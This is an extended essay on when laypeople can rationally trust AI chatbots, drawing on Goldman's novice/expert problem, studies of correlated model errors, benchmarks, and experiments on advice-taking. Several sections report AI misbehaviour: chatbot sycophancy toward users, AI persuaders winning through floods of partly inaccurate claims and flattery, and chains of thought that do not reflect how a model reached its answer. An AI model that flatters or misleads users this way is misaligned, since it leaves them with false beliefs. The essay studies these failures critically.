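Suppose tests show that a program is right about legs like the patient's 95 per cent of the time, but nobody can follow how it reaches its answers. Epistemologists disagree about whether this is enough to justify believing the program. *Internalists* think that what justifies a belief must be accessible to the person who holds it, while *externalists* think it can depend on facts she may be unaware of, such as the reliability of her source. Hila (2025) treats internalist justification as a robust standard of rationality and externalist justification as a reliable way to pass on knowledge.

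In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed an externalist answer called *computational reliabilism*. They were writing about computer simulations, which can involve too many steps for anyone to follow. On their view, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation reliably gives true results. Evidence of its reliability can come from checking whether the program solves its equations correctly, whether its results match observations, and whether they hold under small changes in the assumptions. It can also come from the past successes and failures of similar simulations and from the expert knowledge used to build this one.

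This helps with the problem of Sherlock and Clouseau, whom a listener could not tell apart, because the evidence is public and someone can collect it. But some of that evidence is unavailable for a chatbot. Engineers who simulate a bridge start from equations they already have reason to believe. Most of the numbers inside a language model come from training rather than from a known theory, so the case for its reliability has to rest much more on tests and past performance.

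Lack and colleagues borrow a comparison between AI systems and drugs from the philosopher Alex London. Doctors may prescribe a drug without knowing how it works if good trials show that it helps a certain kind of patient. London thinks the same sort of evidence should justify using an AI system. The comparison is persuasive, but it sets a high standard. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies claiming that AI had outperformed clinicians. The review found that only a tiny fraction of the studies had a design that could support the claim. A drug also stays the same after its trial, whereas a company may replace its chatbot within months.

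Human experts, including the patient's doctor, are often opaque too. Bell calls an expert's opacity *justificatory*, because it hides the reasons for a belief, and an AI system's opacity *explanatory*, because it hides how an algorithm works. If opacity alone ruled out deference, the patient could not defer to her doctor either.

Doctors still differ from AI systems in an important way, because people have a fair idea of what doctors can do. A doctor who can recognise pneumonia on a chest scan can usually be expected to notice a broken rib. Lack and colleagues warn that a program that detects pneumonia well may fail on rarer diseases, unusual cases or scans from a different population. They call it a *fallacy of composition* to infer general competence from success at a narrow task.

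An average score can hide this. Suppose a program is right about 95 per cent of common cases and 60 per cent of rare ones. If the test contains 80 common cases and 20 rare ones, its score is

0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 60 = 88 per cent.

A clinic where half the cases are rare should expect only 77.5 per cent accuracy, and a patient with a rare condition should expect only 60 per cent. Someone who understood how the program worked might foresee this. Without that understanding, people have to test each kind of case separately. So a program's reliability can be enough to justify deferring to it, even when people can't follow how it reaches its answers, but only for the kinds of case that the tests covered.

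### Reasoning on display

Many chatbots seem to offer a way round opacity by showing their reasoning. A *chain of thought* is text that a model generates before its final answer and then uses to produce that answer. It may be a series of steps, such as identifying symptoms, comparing possible causes and rejecting one. Users often see only a summary of it. Models tend to give better answers when they generate this text, but studies have found that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

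Lack and colleagues argue that the displayed text makes people credit a system with hidden understanding. Because the text resembles human deliberation, people naturally describe the system as thinking, and a thing that thinks is something one could defer to. They do not claim that appearing to think is enough to make people defer. Most of us would not ask just any person to work out the dose of a drug. On this account, users defer when they also believe that the system is more capable than they are, a belief that draws on machines' old reputation for precision and objectivity.

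Lack and colleagues present no new data, and they describe the evidence that such misconceptions lead to deference as anecdotal. They also say that a displayed chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. Their argument about how the display affects people is a hypothesis, supported by other researchers' findings on related questions. In one study from before the current generation of chatbots, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". This is the attitude that worries Lack and colleagues, but the participants were responding to a different kind of explanation. Lack and colleagues also report that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see one of Google's AI-written summaries click through to check the source. This shows that people rarely check, but not that they believe what they read.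 Medical experiments provide more relevant evidence. In these, explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice without necessarily helping them to tell good advice from bad.

Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking models for reasons, which goes further than their evidence supports. They are right that a plausible chain of thought does not show that the answer is correct, or even how the model arrived at it. But the text may contain claims that the user can check. If the patient has recently travelled and reads "no recent travel, so a clot is less likely", she can correct the mistake and ask again, whether or not that line influenced the first answer.

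## How a layperson can judge a source

Suppose the doctor says the patient's leg is infected, the chatbot says she has a clot, and she does not know enough about medicine to settle the matter. Even if she may trust a source by default when she has no reason to doubt it, she cannot believe both. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/expert problem and asked whether a novice can have good grounds for preferring one expert to another.

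Goldman thought Hardwig was too gloomy in describing a layperson's trust in experts as blind. A patient who lacks her doctor's reasons may still have reasons to think they are better than a rival doctor's. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about human experts, and some of this evidence is much less useful for judging a chatbot.

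### Skill in argument

Goldman divides an expert's statements into *exoteric* ones, which a novice can check, and *esoteric* ones, which she cannot. "Your left calf is three centimetres thicker than your right" is exoteric, because the patient can measure her own calves. A claim about what the difference means for her veins is esoteric. Most of an expert's argument is esoteric, so a novice can seldom accept the conclusion based on the argument alone.

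A layperson might still learn something from how experts argue. Suppose two doctors debate a patient's case in front of her. Whenever the second offers evidence, the first offers a rebuttal, and the second never rebuts the first. The patient can't tell whether the rebuttals are any good, but the best explanation for the pattern may be that the first doctor knows more. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies, which suggest that a speaker has met the objections before. He considers this a far weaker sign, since well-coached witnesses can reply the same way.

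AI systems are now extremely good at this sort of performance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could earn cash bonuses. They moved people 8.3 points further towards the proposal than an unrelated chat did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Most of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and still lost by 4.1 points.

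The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

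Being able to readily cite facts about a subject is some evidence of expertise in a person, because people usually have to study the subject to learn them. It is much weaker evidence in a system that could argue just as fluently for the opposite view. If the patient asked her chatbot to argue that she had an infection, and then that she had a clot, it would probably make a good case for each.

The experiments did not test Goldman's suggestion directly, because nobody watched an AI system debate an expert. They concerned policies rather than diagnoses, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. A persuasive chatbot may therefore be right, but its persuasiveness is a poor reason to think so. The patient will do better to check its exoteric claims.

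### Agreement among experts

The patient could count how many experts are on each side instead of listening to the argument. Goldman objects to this, starting with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more when a thousand followers repeat him.

Goldman proves the point with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim that the leg is infected, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. The strength of their combined testimony is how many times more likely it is that both would believe H if H were true than if it were false. This equals

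When source X believes a claim and source Y agrees, a layperson can judge how strongly this supports the claim by multiplying two ratios. The first is the probability that X would believe the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. The second is the probability that Y would agree with X if the claim were true, divided by the probability that Y would agree with X if it were false.

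The first fraction is the strength of X's opinion alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so Y adds nothing. If Y instead follows X 80 per cent of the time, whether X is right or wrong, the fraction is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

A second source's agreement counts only if that source is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis makes the odds of an infection 9 to 1. A colleague reads his notes, and she would agree with 95 per cent of his correct diagnoses and 50 per cent of his mistaken ones. Her agreement multiplies the odds by 1.9, which raises the probability of an infection from 90 per cent to about 94. Her agreement can count even though she worked from his notes, as long as she would catch some of his mistakes.

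David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reply with the example of a weather forecaster. Sensible people who know the forecaster's record believe whatever he says about tomorrow's weather. They may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, so their trust in him is evidence that he is worth trusting.

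Suppose a newcomer thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90 per cent of the time) or useless (right 50 per cent of the time). She should expect him to be right 70 per cent of the time. Then she meets a local who follows him. If locals are three times as likely to follow a good forecaster as a useless one, the chance that he is good rises to 75 per cent, and she should now expect him to be right 80 per cent of the time. If she had already known exactly how reliable he was, meeting the local would not have changed her estimate.

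So David Coady is right about listeners who are unsure of the source, including most laypeople, and Goldman is right about the rest. In a review of David Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra (2014) applies the same reasoning to climate science. Even if most climate scientists rely on the work of a few colleagues, they are well placed to know whose work to rely on, so a layperson has good reason to side with the majority.

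Zach Barnett (not the Barnett of the Sherlock and Clouseau example) offers a test in *Belief Dependence* that is easy to apply to machines. If learning one opinion lets you predict another with certainty, the second adds nothing. In his example, Dawn tells the sex of a chicken from its head movements, while millions of other people tell it from the way the bird struts. Each method is 90 per cent reliable, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should think the two about equally likely, because everyone is using one of only two methods. In the same way, a thousand people who put the same question to the same chatbot have consulted roughly one source.

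### Several chatbots that agree

A cautious patient might ask several chatbots. The philosopher Jack Wright distinguishes two ways experts can be independent: they may decide for themselves, or they may have different perspectives. Chatbots from different companies produce their answers separately, but they have learned from much of the same text, so they may well have the first kind of independence without much of the second.

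Researchers can measure whether two models err independently by looking at questions that both get wrong. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, two models that erred at random would choose the same wrong option a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree on their errors substantially more often than that. For one pair of related models from the same company, the figure was 97 per cent. Models were more likely to agree on errors if they shared a developer or a basic design, and also if they were accurate. Two excellent systems therefore do not check each other as well as one might hope, though this is no reason to prefer inaccurate models, which make more mistakes.

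*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern in a test of legal knowledge. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. A user who doesn't know which model is best might still gain from a vote, but she would gain much less than she would from 15 independent advisers.

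To see how much shared errors matter, suppose two chatbots are each right on 80 per cent of questions with four possible answers. If their errors are independent, both are right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent of the time, and they give the same wrong answer only about 1.3 per cent of the time. When they agree, they are right with probability

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.013) ≈ 98 per cent.

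Now suppose that whenever one is wrong, the other is also wrong 70 per cent of the time, and that they then give the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, as in the Colombian test. Both are right on 74 per cent of questions, and they share a wrong answer on about 12 per cent (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.87). When they agree, they are right with probability

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.12) ≈ 86 per cent.

The second chatbot has raised the patient's confidence from 80 per cent to 86, when she might have expected 98.

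Disagreement between chatbots is more useful to the layperson than agreement. If one chatbot says "infection" and another says "clot", at least one is wrong, and she knows she has to ask someone else. In the Colombian test, at least one of the models had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, although voting could not pick it out. Asking several chatbots may therefore be a good way to list possibilities for a doctor to consider, even if it is a poor way to confirm one.

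### Credentials

Goldman treats a degree or licence as another form of agreement, because the people who award it are satisfied that the trainee has mastered the methods and accepts the facts they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore worth no more than the judgement of those who award it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but very doubtful expertise.

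A doctor has a licence, and the closest thing a chatbot has is a good mark in a medical exam. That mark is weaker evidence of competence for a chatbot than for a doctor. A written exam can leave out a great deal because the candidates have also spent years working with patients, supervised by doctors who could fail them, whereas a chatbot may have passed only the written exam.

Goldman also thought that if some experts have proved their ability, the people they train have probably acquired it too. This is a large part of why a patient can trust a young doctor with no record of his own. It is a weaker reason to trust a chatbot, which has learned from medical textbooks but also from advertisements, novels and arguments between strangers. Nor has any teacher watched the chatbot at work and decided that it was ready. Outside evaluators could supply appraisals closer to those Goldman had in mind,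 if laypeople can tell which evaluators to trust.

### Interests and flattery

When two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it is common sense to believe the other. Goldman adds that interests can distort the opinions of sincere people too. He cites a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* of published reports on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38 per cent of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Bias might not explain the whole gap, because companies may have mainly funded studies of drugs they expected to do well. But a reader who cannot tell how much of the gap is due to bias should give less weight to a favourable report funded by a company.

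Evidence about an individual's interests is unusually practical because laypeople can often find it. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for them to notice. Goldman gives the example of a research community that exaggerates its findings to outsiders because it is competing for funds. Everyone a layperson might ask for a second opinion then has the same motive to exaggerate.

The company behind a chatbot wants people to keep using it, which can lead to *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it because it had made the chatbot too flattering and agreeable. Rival companies also want satisfied users, so comparing one chatbot with another may not reveal the problem.

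The direction of a chatbot's sycophancy depends on who is asking, unlike the drug companies' bias. A reader can discount a company's praise of its own drug because she knows which result the company favours. A sycophantic chatbot tends to suggest a clot to a patient who fears one and an infection to a patient who would rather not go to hospital.

Suppose infection and a clot are equally likely, and the chatbot's own judgement is right 80 per cent of the time. The patient writes that she is sure she has a clot. Half the time the chatbot agrees with her regardless, and otherwise it gives its own judgement. If she has a clot, it will say "clot" 90 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8). If she has an infection, it will still say "clot" 60 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Its agreement therefore makes a clot only 1.5 times as likely as an infection, whereas the same answer to a neutral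 question would have made it 4 times as likely. If the chatbot always agreed with her, it would be what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, in this case of the patient's own opinion.

The AI's disagreement is still as informative as ever. On the same figures, it contradicts her 40 per cent of the time when she is wrong and 10 per cent of the time when she is right, so the odds are 4 to 1 that she is wrong. A user who suspects flattery should therefore take disagreement seriously and give less weight to agreement. Better still, she can describe her symptoms without saying what she thinks they mean. If she has already said it, she can start a new conversation and leave it out.

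### Track records and eclipses

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, but it is unclear how a novice could use them. She would have to know which of an expert's past answers were right, and novices generally lack that knowledge.

His solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. He imagines someone in 2000 predicting an eclipse of the Sun over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in the street in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see. If the same person is repeatedly right about such things in advance, she must have some way of knowing them, and novices can conclude this without learning any astronomy. Similarly, someone who has no idea how to mend an air conditioner can tell whether it is blowing cold air again.

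A record of correct answers is most impressive when each question had many possible answers. Someone who guesses at five yes-or-no questions will get them all right once in 32 attempts on average, but only once in 100,000 if each question has ten equally likely answers. Goldman points out that a doctor who picks an effective medicine has picked it from tens of thousands.

A doctor's track record is harder to judge than an astronomer's. If a patient's leg is better after a week of antibiotics, the doctor may have been right, or the leg may have been healing anyway. Goldman recognizes this problem and says a novice should compare treated cases with untreated ones, but the patient has only their own case to go by. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives a similar example. If your new brake pads work well, you know your mechanic is good at fitting them, but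 not whether you needed them.

### Reading a benchmark

Other people have already done much of the scoring for AI systems, using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers on which anyone can compare one system with another. Benchmarks in principle give the patient a better record for her chatbot than she will ever see for her doctor, but the scores are hard for a layperson to interpret.

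Sometimes the "known" answers are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the results of 37 language models on a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, all or all but one of the models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of those cases, the models had lost marks for a correct answer, because either the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Six questions in 12,000 hardly affect a score, but this method finds only the faulty questions on which nearly all the models give the same answer.

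The result also complicates the evidence about agreement. When these models were almost unanimous, they were usually right and the answer key was wrong. When models in the Colombian test shared an answer that the key marked wrong, the researchers attributed the agreement to shared misconceptions. A layperson who sees only that the chatbots agree can't tell which has happened, because working that out takes expert knowledge.

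The questions used to test an AI model may differ from the ones a layperson asks it. Suppose a tenant in Bogotá wants to know whether her landlord can evict her. A model's score of 90.5 per cent on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law is encouraging, but whoever wrote the test decided which facts to include and listed the possible answers. The tenant has to decide for herself which facts to include. The model may also have seen some of the test questions during training, in which case its score partly measures memory.

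In a trial at Oxford, language models identified medical conditions well when they worked alone, but members of the public who used them did not. A model's score when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a patient will do with its help.

It is easy to see how good advice could get lost. The user has to give the chatbot the facts that matter, the chatbot has to reach the right answer, and the user has to recognise that answer among the other things it mentions. Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time when it has all the facts, but users supply them in only 60 per cent of cases and take the right answer away from 70 per cent of the conversations that contain it. If missing any of these steps leads to failure, users will end up with the right condition only

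0.95 × 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 40 per cent

of the time. A perfect model would raise this only to 42 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a company could improve its benchmark score without helping patients much. The record the patient needs is one for people like her using the chatbot, and a test of the chatbot alone cannot provide it.

### Whether to give up on the problem

Levy thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve Goldman's problem. He accepts that all five kinds of evidence help to distinguish good experts from bad ones, and that people already use them. But he argues that in disputes where a novice really can't tell whom to trust, she would need expertise to apply this evidence.

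He illustrates this with climate change. When told that most climate scientists agree, a contrarian will answer that the consensus is groupthink. To judge that answer, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists should rely on one another, and the right amount differs between fields. Contrarians have found allies with excellent credentials, including Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Each side accuses the other of being motivated by money. Contrarians even dispute the temperature record, so the novice cannot simply look up whose predictions came true.

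Levy compares the novice with an expert who judges a field outside his own, which philosophers call *epistemic trespassing*. Understanding how viruses evolve does not qualify someone to say whether a lockdown does more good than harm. If trained scientists are unreliable when they judge other fields, novices are unlikely to do better.

Levy argues that people use Goldman's evidence to *extend* trust they already have. A reader of the *New York Times* and a viewer of Fox News both see a caption giving an expert's university, and both respond sensibly to it. If one of them ends up with worse beliefs, that is because they started out trusting worse sources, and checking more credentials would not help. Levy's advice is to "trust well", which he admits may not be very useful. He would rather change people's surroundings so that sources that look trustworthy actually are.

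Levy's argument is convincing about organised deception, and part of it fits AI systems well. He worries about "sophisticated mimics of expertise", and a chatbot can write like a doctor whether or not it is right. But his argument is weaker outside the disputes he chose. He says that if a track record could settle such a dispute, we would already have used it. That is plausible for a dispute that has gone on for decades, but much less so for a chatbot released last week, which hardly anyone has had time to check.

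Levy also concedes, in a footnote, that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one, because a novice can build on whatever the experts agree about. Relying on such agreement is often the patient's best option. Her doctor and her chatbot give different diagnoses for her leg, but their answers may well agree that an ultrasound scan would settle the question. If so, she can ask for the scan without deciding which source is more reliable.

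The most serious difficulty is that if people can only extend the trust they already have, nobody's trust is better founded than anyone else's, except by luck. Goldman's eclipse example suggests that people can also gain new grounds for trust by checking a prediction themselves. The people in Santa Fe will not need to trust a university or a newspaper to see whether the sky goes dark, and if it does, they will have a reason to believe astronomers about other things. Few of the patient's questions are as easy to settle, but some are. If the chatbot tells her that the redness will fade within three days of starting the antibiotics, she can draw a line round it in pen tonight and check it on the third day.

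## How well people match their trust to a source's reliability

On the third day, the patient can check her pen line to see whether the chatbot was right about the redness. If it was wrong, she should put less trust in the rest of what it said. *Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the source is. Psychologists began studying how people adjust their trust in human sources long before there were chatbots.

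### How far people move towards advice

In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published an experiment in which students read identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, was said to come either from Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the atomic bomb, or from *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Students were more likely to adopt an article's view if it was attributed to a credible source. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source.

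This shows that people respond to a source's reputation, but not whether they respond by the right amount. *Judge-advisor experiments* can measure that. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The *weight of advice* is how far the judge moves towards the advice, as a share of the whole distance:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

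Suppose a judge guesses that the US Constitution was signed in 1760, an adviser says 1790, and she settles on 1770. Her weight of advice, the fraction of the distance she moved toward the adviser's answer, is (1770 − 1760) / (1790 − 1760), or about 0.33. It would be 0 if she had ignored the adviser, 0.5 if she had split the difference and 1 if she had adopted his answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, report that people usually move only about a third of the way, even though averaging the two estimates would make them more accurate.

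The cost of this habit depends on the adviser. Suppose the judge and the adviser are equally good, each typically ten years out, and their errors are independent. If she gives his advice a weight of *w*, her typical error in years will be

10 × √((1 − *w*)² + *w*²).

Her final answer is typically 10 years out if she ignores him, about 7.5 if she moves a third of the way towards his answer and about 7.1 if she moves halfway, so she loses very little by stopping at a third. If the adviser is typically only five years out, moving a third of the way leaves her about 6.9 years out. Adopting his answer would reduce that to 5, and giving it the best weight, 0.8, would reduce it to about 4.5. Underweighting advice therefore does almost no harm when the two are equally accurate, but it adds much more error when the adviser knows much more.

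The usual explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. The judge may remember why she said 1760, but she sees only the adviser's answer of 1790, not the reasons for it. People also tend to overrate their own accuracy.

People do take some account of an adviser's quality. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which judges relied more on advisers with better records. In some of these, judges could tell good advisers from bad ones without ever learning the right answers. For example, someone who doesn't know when the Constitution was signed can still recognize a poor adviser if he dates it to 1450, or if he will only say that it was signed between 1100 and 2020.

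Early research on advice from computers seemed contradictory. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described *algorithm aversion*: people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the program was more accurate. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues described *algorithm appreciation*: people gave the same estimate more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Since people give human advice too little weight, the extra weight may only have brought them closer to the right amount. The programs in these studies produced only numbers and could not argue for them.

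### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments with advisers that could argue. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. In the first two experiments, participants got about half the questions right.

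Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. Except in part of the fourth experiment, the researchers used a language model as the adviser and told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the percentage of participants who then switched to the adviser's answer.

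| Experiment | Participant's first answer to the fifth question | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 | Confident and right | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3 | Confident and right | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| 4, AI adviser | Confident | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |
| 4, human adviser | Confident | Yes | 51 | 45 | – |

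"Feedback" means that the participant saw the correct answer after each conversation. With feedback, people followed a helpful AI adviser much more often than an unhelpful one. Without it, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to how often people followed it. In the third experiment, people followed the unhelpful adviser more often than the helpful one, 48 per cent to 38, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

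The third experiment tested people's resistance most severely, because the adviser's fifth answer always contradicted the answer each participant had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95 per cent. The 67 per cent who followed the helpful adviser had matched their trust to its perfect record until then, and they gave up a correct answer partly because of that trust, so calibrated trust still leaves people exposed to a good source's mistakes.

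In the first experiment, 61 per cent followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times out of four. This may have been reasonable. The user described earlier starts out as if she had already seen a chatbot give nine right answers and one wrong one, so after four more wrong answers she should estimate its reliability at 9/14, or 64 per cent. Participants were unsure about the fifth question, and their average confidence of 21 on the researchers' scale amounts to thinking one's own answer about 60 per cent likely to be right. With that level of confidence, the user should still side with the adviser, though only by a narrow margin.

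A participant might have wondered why the adviser was always wrong. If it was misleading her on purpose, she should have believed the opposite of whatever it said. Participants who had the unhelpful adviser rated it unreliable, but they thought it was about as likely to be honestly mistaken as to be deceiving them on purpose.

### What people learn without feedback

Jones and colleagues expected judges to recognise good advisers without feedback, as judges in some earlier experiments had. One explanation for the different result is that people treat an adviser's agreement with them as a sign of quality, which works only for people who are usually right themselves.

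Suppose a participant is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and her errors are independent of her advisers'. She will agree with an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time on

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent

of questions, and with one who is right half the time on only 50 per cent. She can therefore tell them apart by counting agreements. If she is right only half the time herself, she will agree with both on 50 per cent of questions and learn nothing. Jones and colleagues had chosen questions so that each participant was wrong on half of the first four and disagreed with the adviser on half, which removed this clue. A user who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is often in much the same position.

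Participants without feedback sometimes resisted false claims. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them during the first four conversations, they switched to its answer 83 per cent of the time if it was helpful and 53 per cent if it was unhelpful. But by the fifth question they trusted the two advisers equally. They had doubted particular claims without lowering their opinion of the source, perhaps because they were not sure enough of their own answers to count the disagreements as the adviser's mistakes.

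Across the four experiments, people resisted false claims better than true ones only when they were already confident. Jones and colleagues estimate that when someone was 90 per cent confident, an AI adviser was about 17 percentage points more likely to persuade them of a true claim than a false one. At 50 per cent confidence, the gap was about one point. This resistance offers limited protection, because people usually ask about things they are unsure of. Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

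These experiments probably overstate how easily chatbots mislead people. Participants earned nothing for being right, most were students at one American university, and the advisers argued for false answers on purpose. A chatbot that is always wrong is also unrealistic. Comparing helpful advisers with mixed ones is closer to ordinary life, but the results varied. In the first experiment, helpful advisers changed people's confidence more than mixed ones did, but the difference in how many people switched could have been chance. In the fourth experiment, the difference in switching was large.

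### Human advisers and flattery

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Across all conversations, including those in which participants agreed with the adviser from the start, they ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human adviser's 65 per cent. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, before participants had a track record to judge by, the figures were 83 and 50 per cent. Trust in the AI advisers started high and fell when feedback showed mistakes.

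A record of four right answers raised people's trust in the AI advisers far more than in the human ones, probably because the human advisers were other participants, who often knew nothing about the question. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, against 5 per cent for the AI. One claimed that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. A participant could learn from feedback that this adviser had picked the right answer, but she had also heard the bad explanation. We therefore can't infer much from this comparison about how people would choose between a chatbot and a doctor, since doctors can usually explain their advice.

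To study what made an AI adviser persuasive, the researchers had another language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. When the adviser's opening message flattered the participant, the odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, equivalent to a 71 per cent chance instead of 50 per cent. This is only a correlation, although the analysis controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation and whether they had disagreed. Flattery was also not essential, since GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, persuaded most participants while flattering them in 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent of comparable conversations for its predecessor.

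In the first three experiments, people who said they enjoy thinking hard were more difficult to persuade, but those who rated themselves knowledgeable about the subject were not. So a physics student who trusts her knowledge of physics may be as easy to persuade as anyone else if she does not work through the argument.

### Correct and faulty help with puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They looked for it in three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

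Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), from Wharton Executive Education, part of the researchers' own business school, reports that people who consulted the chatbot scored 25 percentage points above the unaided group when it was right and 15 points below when it was wrong. Their confidence rose even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Kyle Orland, in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, reports that participants accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time.

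The gain from a right answer was larger than the loss from a wrong one, so the chatbot did not have to be very good to be worth consulting. If the gain and the loss stay the same however often the chatbot is right, and it is right with probability *p*, then consulting it changes a person's expected score by

25*p* − 15(1 − *p*)

points. This is positive whenever *p* is above 0.375. With a chatbot that is right half the time, people gain 5 points on average. They would gain more if they could spot its mistakes, but they were better off with it than without it.

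Wharton Executive Education acknowledges that deferring may be entirely rational when an AI system is more accurate than human judgement. This matters because participants did not know that the chatbot was faulty. Someone who has seen chatbots solve hundreds of such puzzles has good reason to accept the next solution without checking it, so here too a high rate of overreliance does not prove that people were careless.

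There is better evidence that people were not checking as carefully as they could. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people rejected 20 per cent of a chatbot's faulty advice in ordinary conditions and 42 per cent when researchers paid for correct answers and gave immediate feedback. The chatbot's mistakes were no easier to see in the second case, so many people must have been able to catch them all along. Even so, faulty answers lowered accuracy with or without these incentives, and also under time pressure. Shaw and Nave found that people surrendered more if they trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability.

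### The willingness to say "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can also decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI advice changes that choice in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants typed their answers and could always say that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and they chose a model that got nearly all the questions wrong.

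In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could ask the AI. A repeat of the experiment used stored answers instead of the live model, and the rates were 44 and 3 per cent. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen whether or not people asked for it, and the rates were 35 and 1 per cent.

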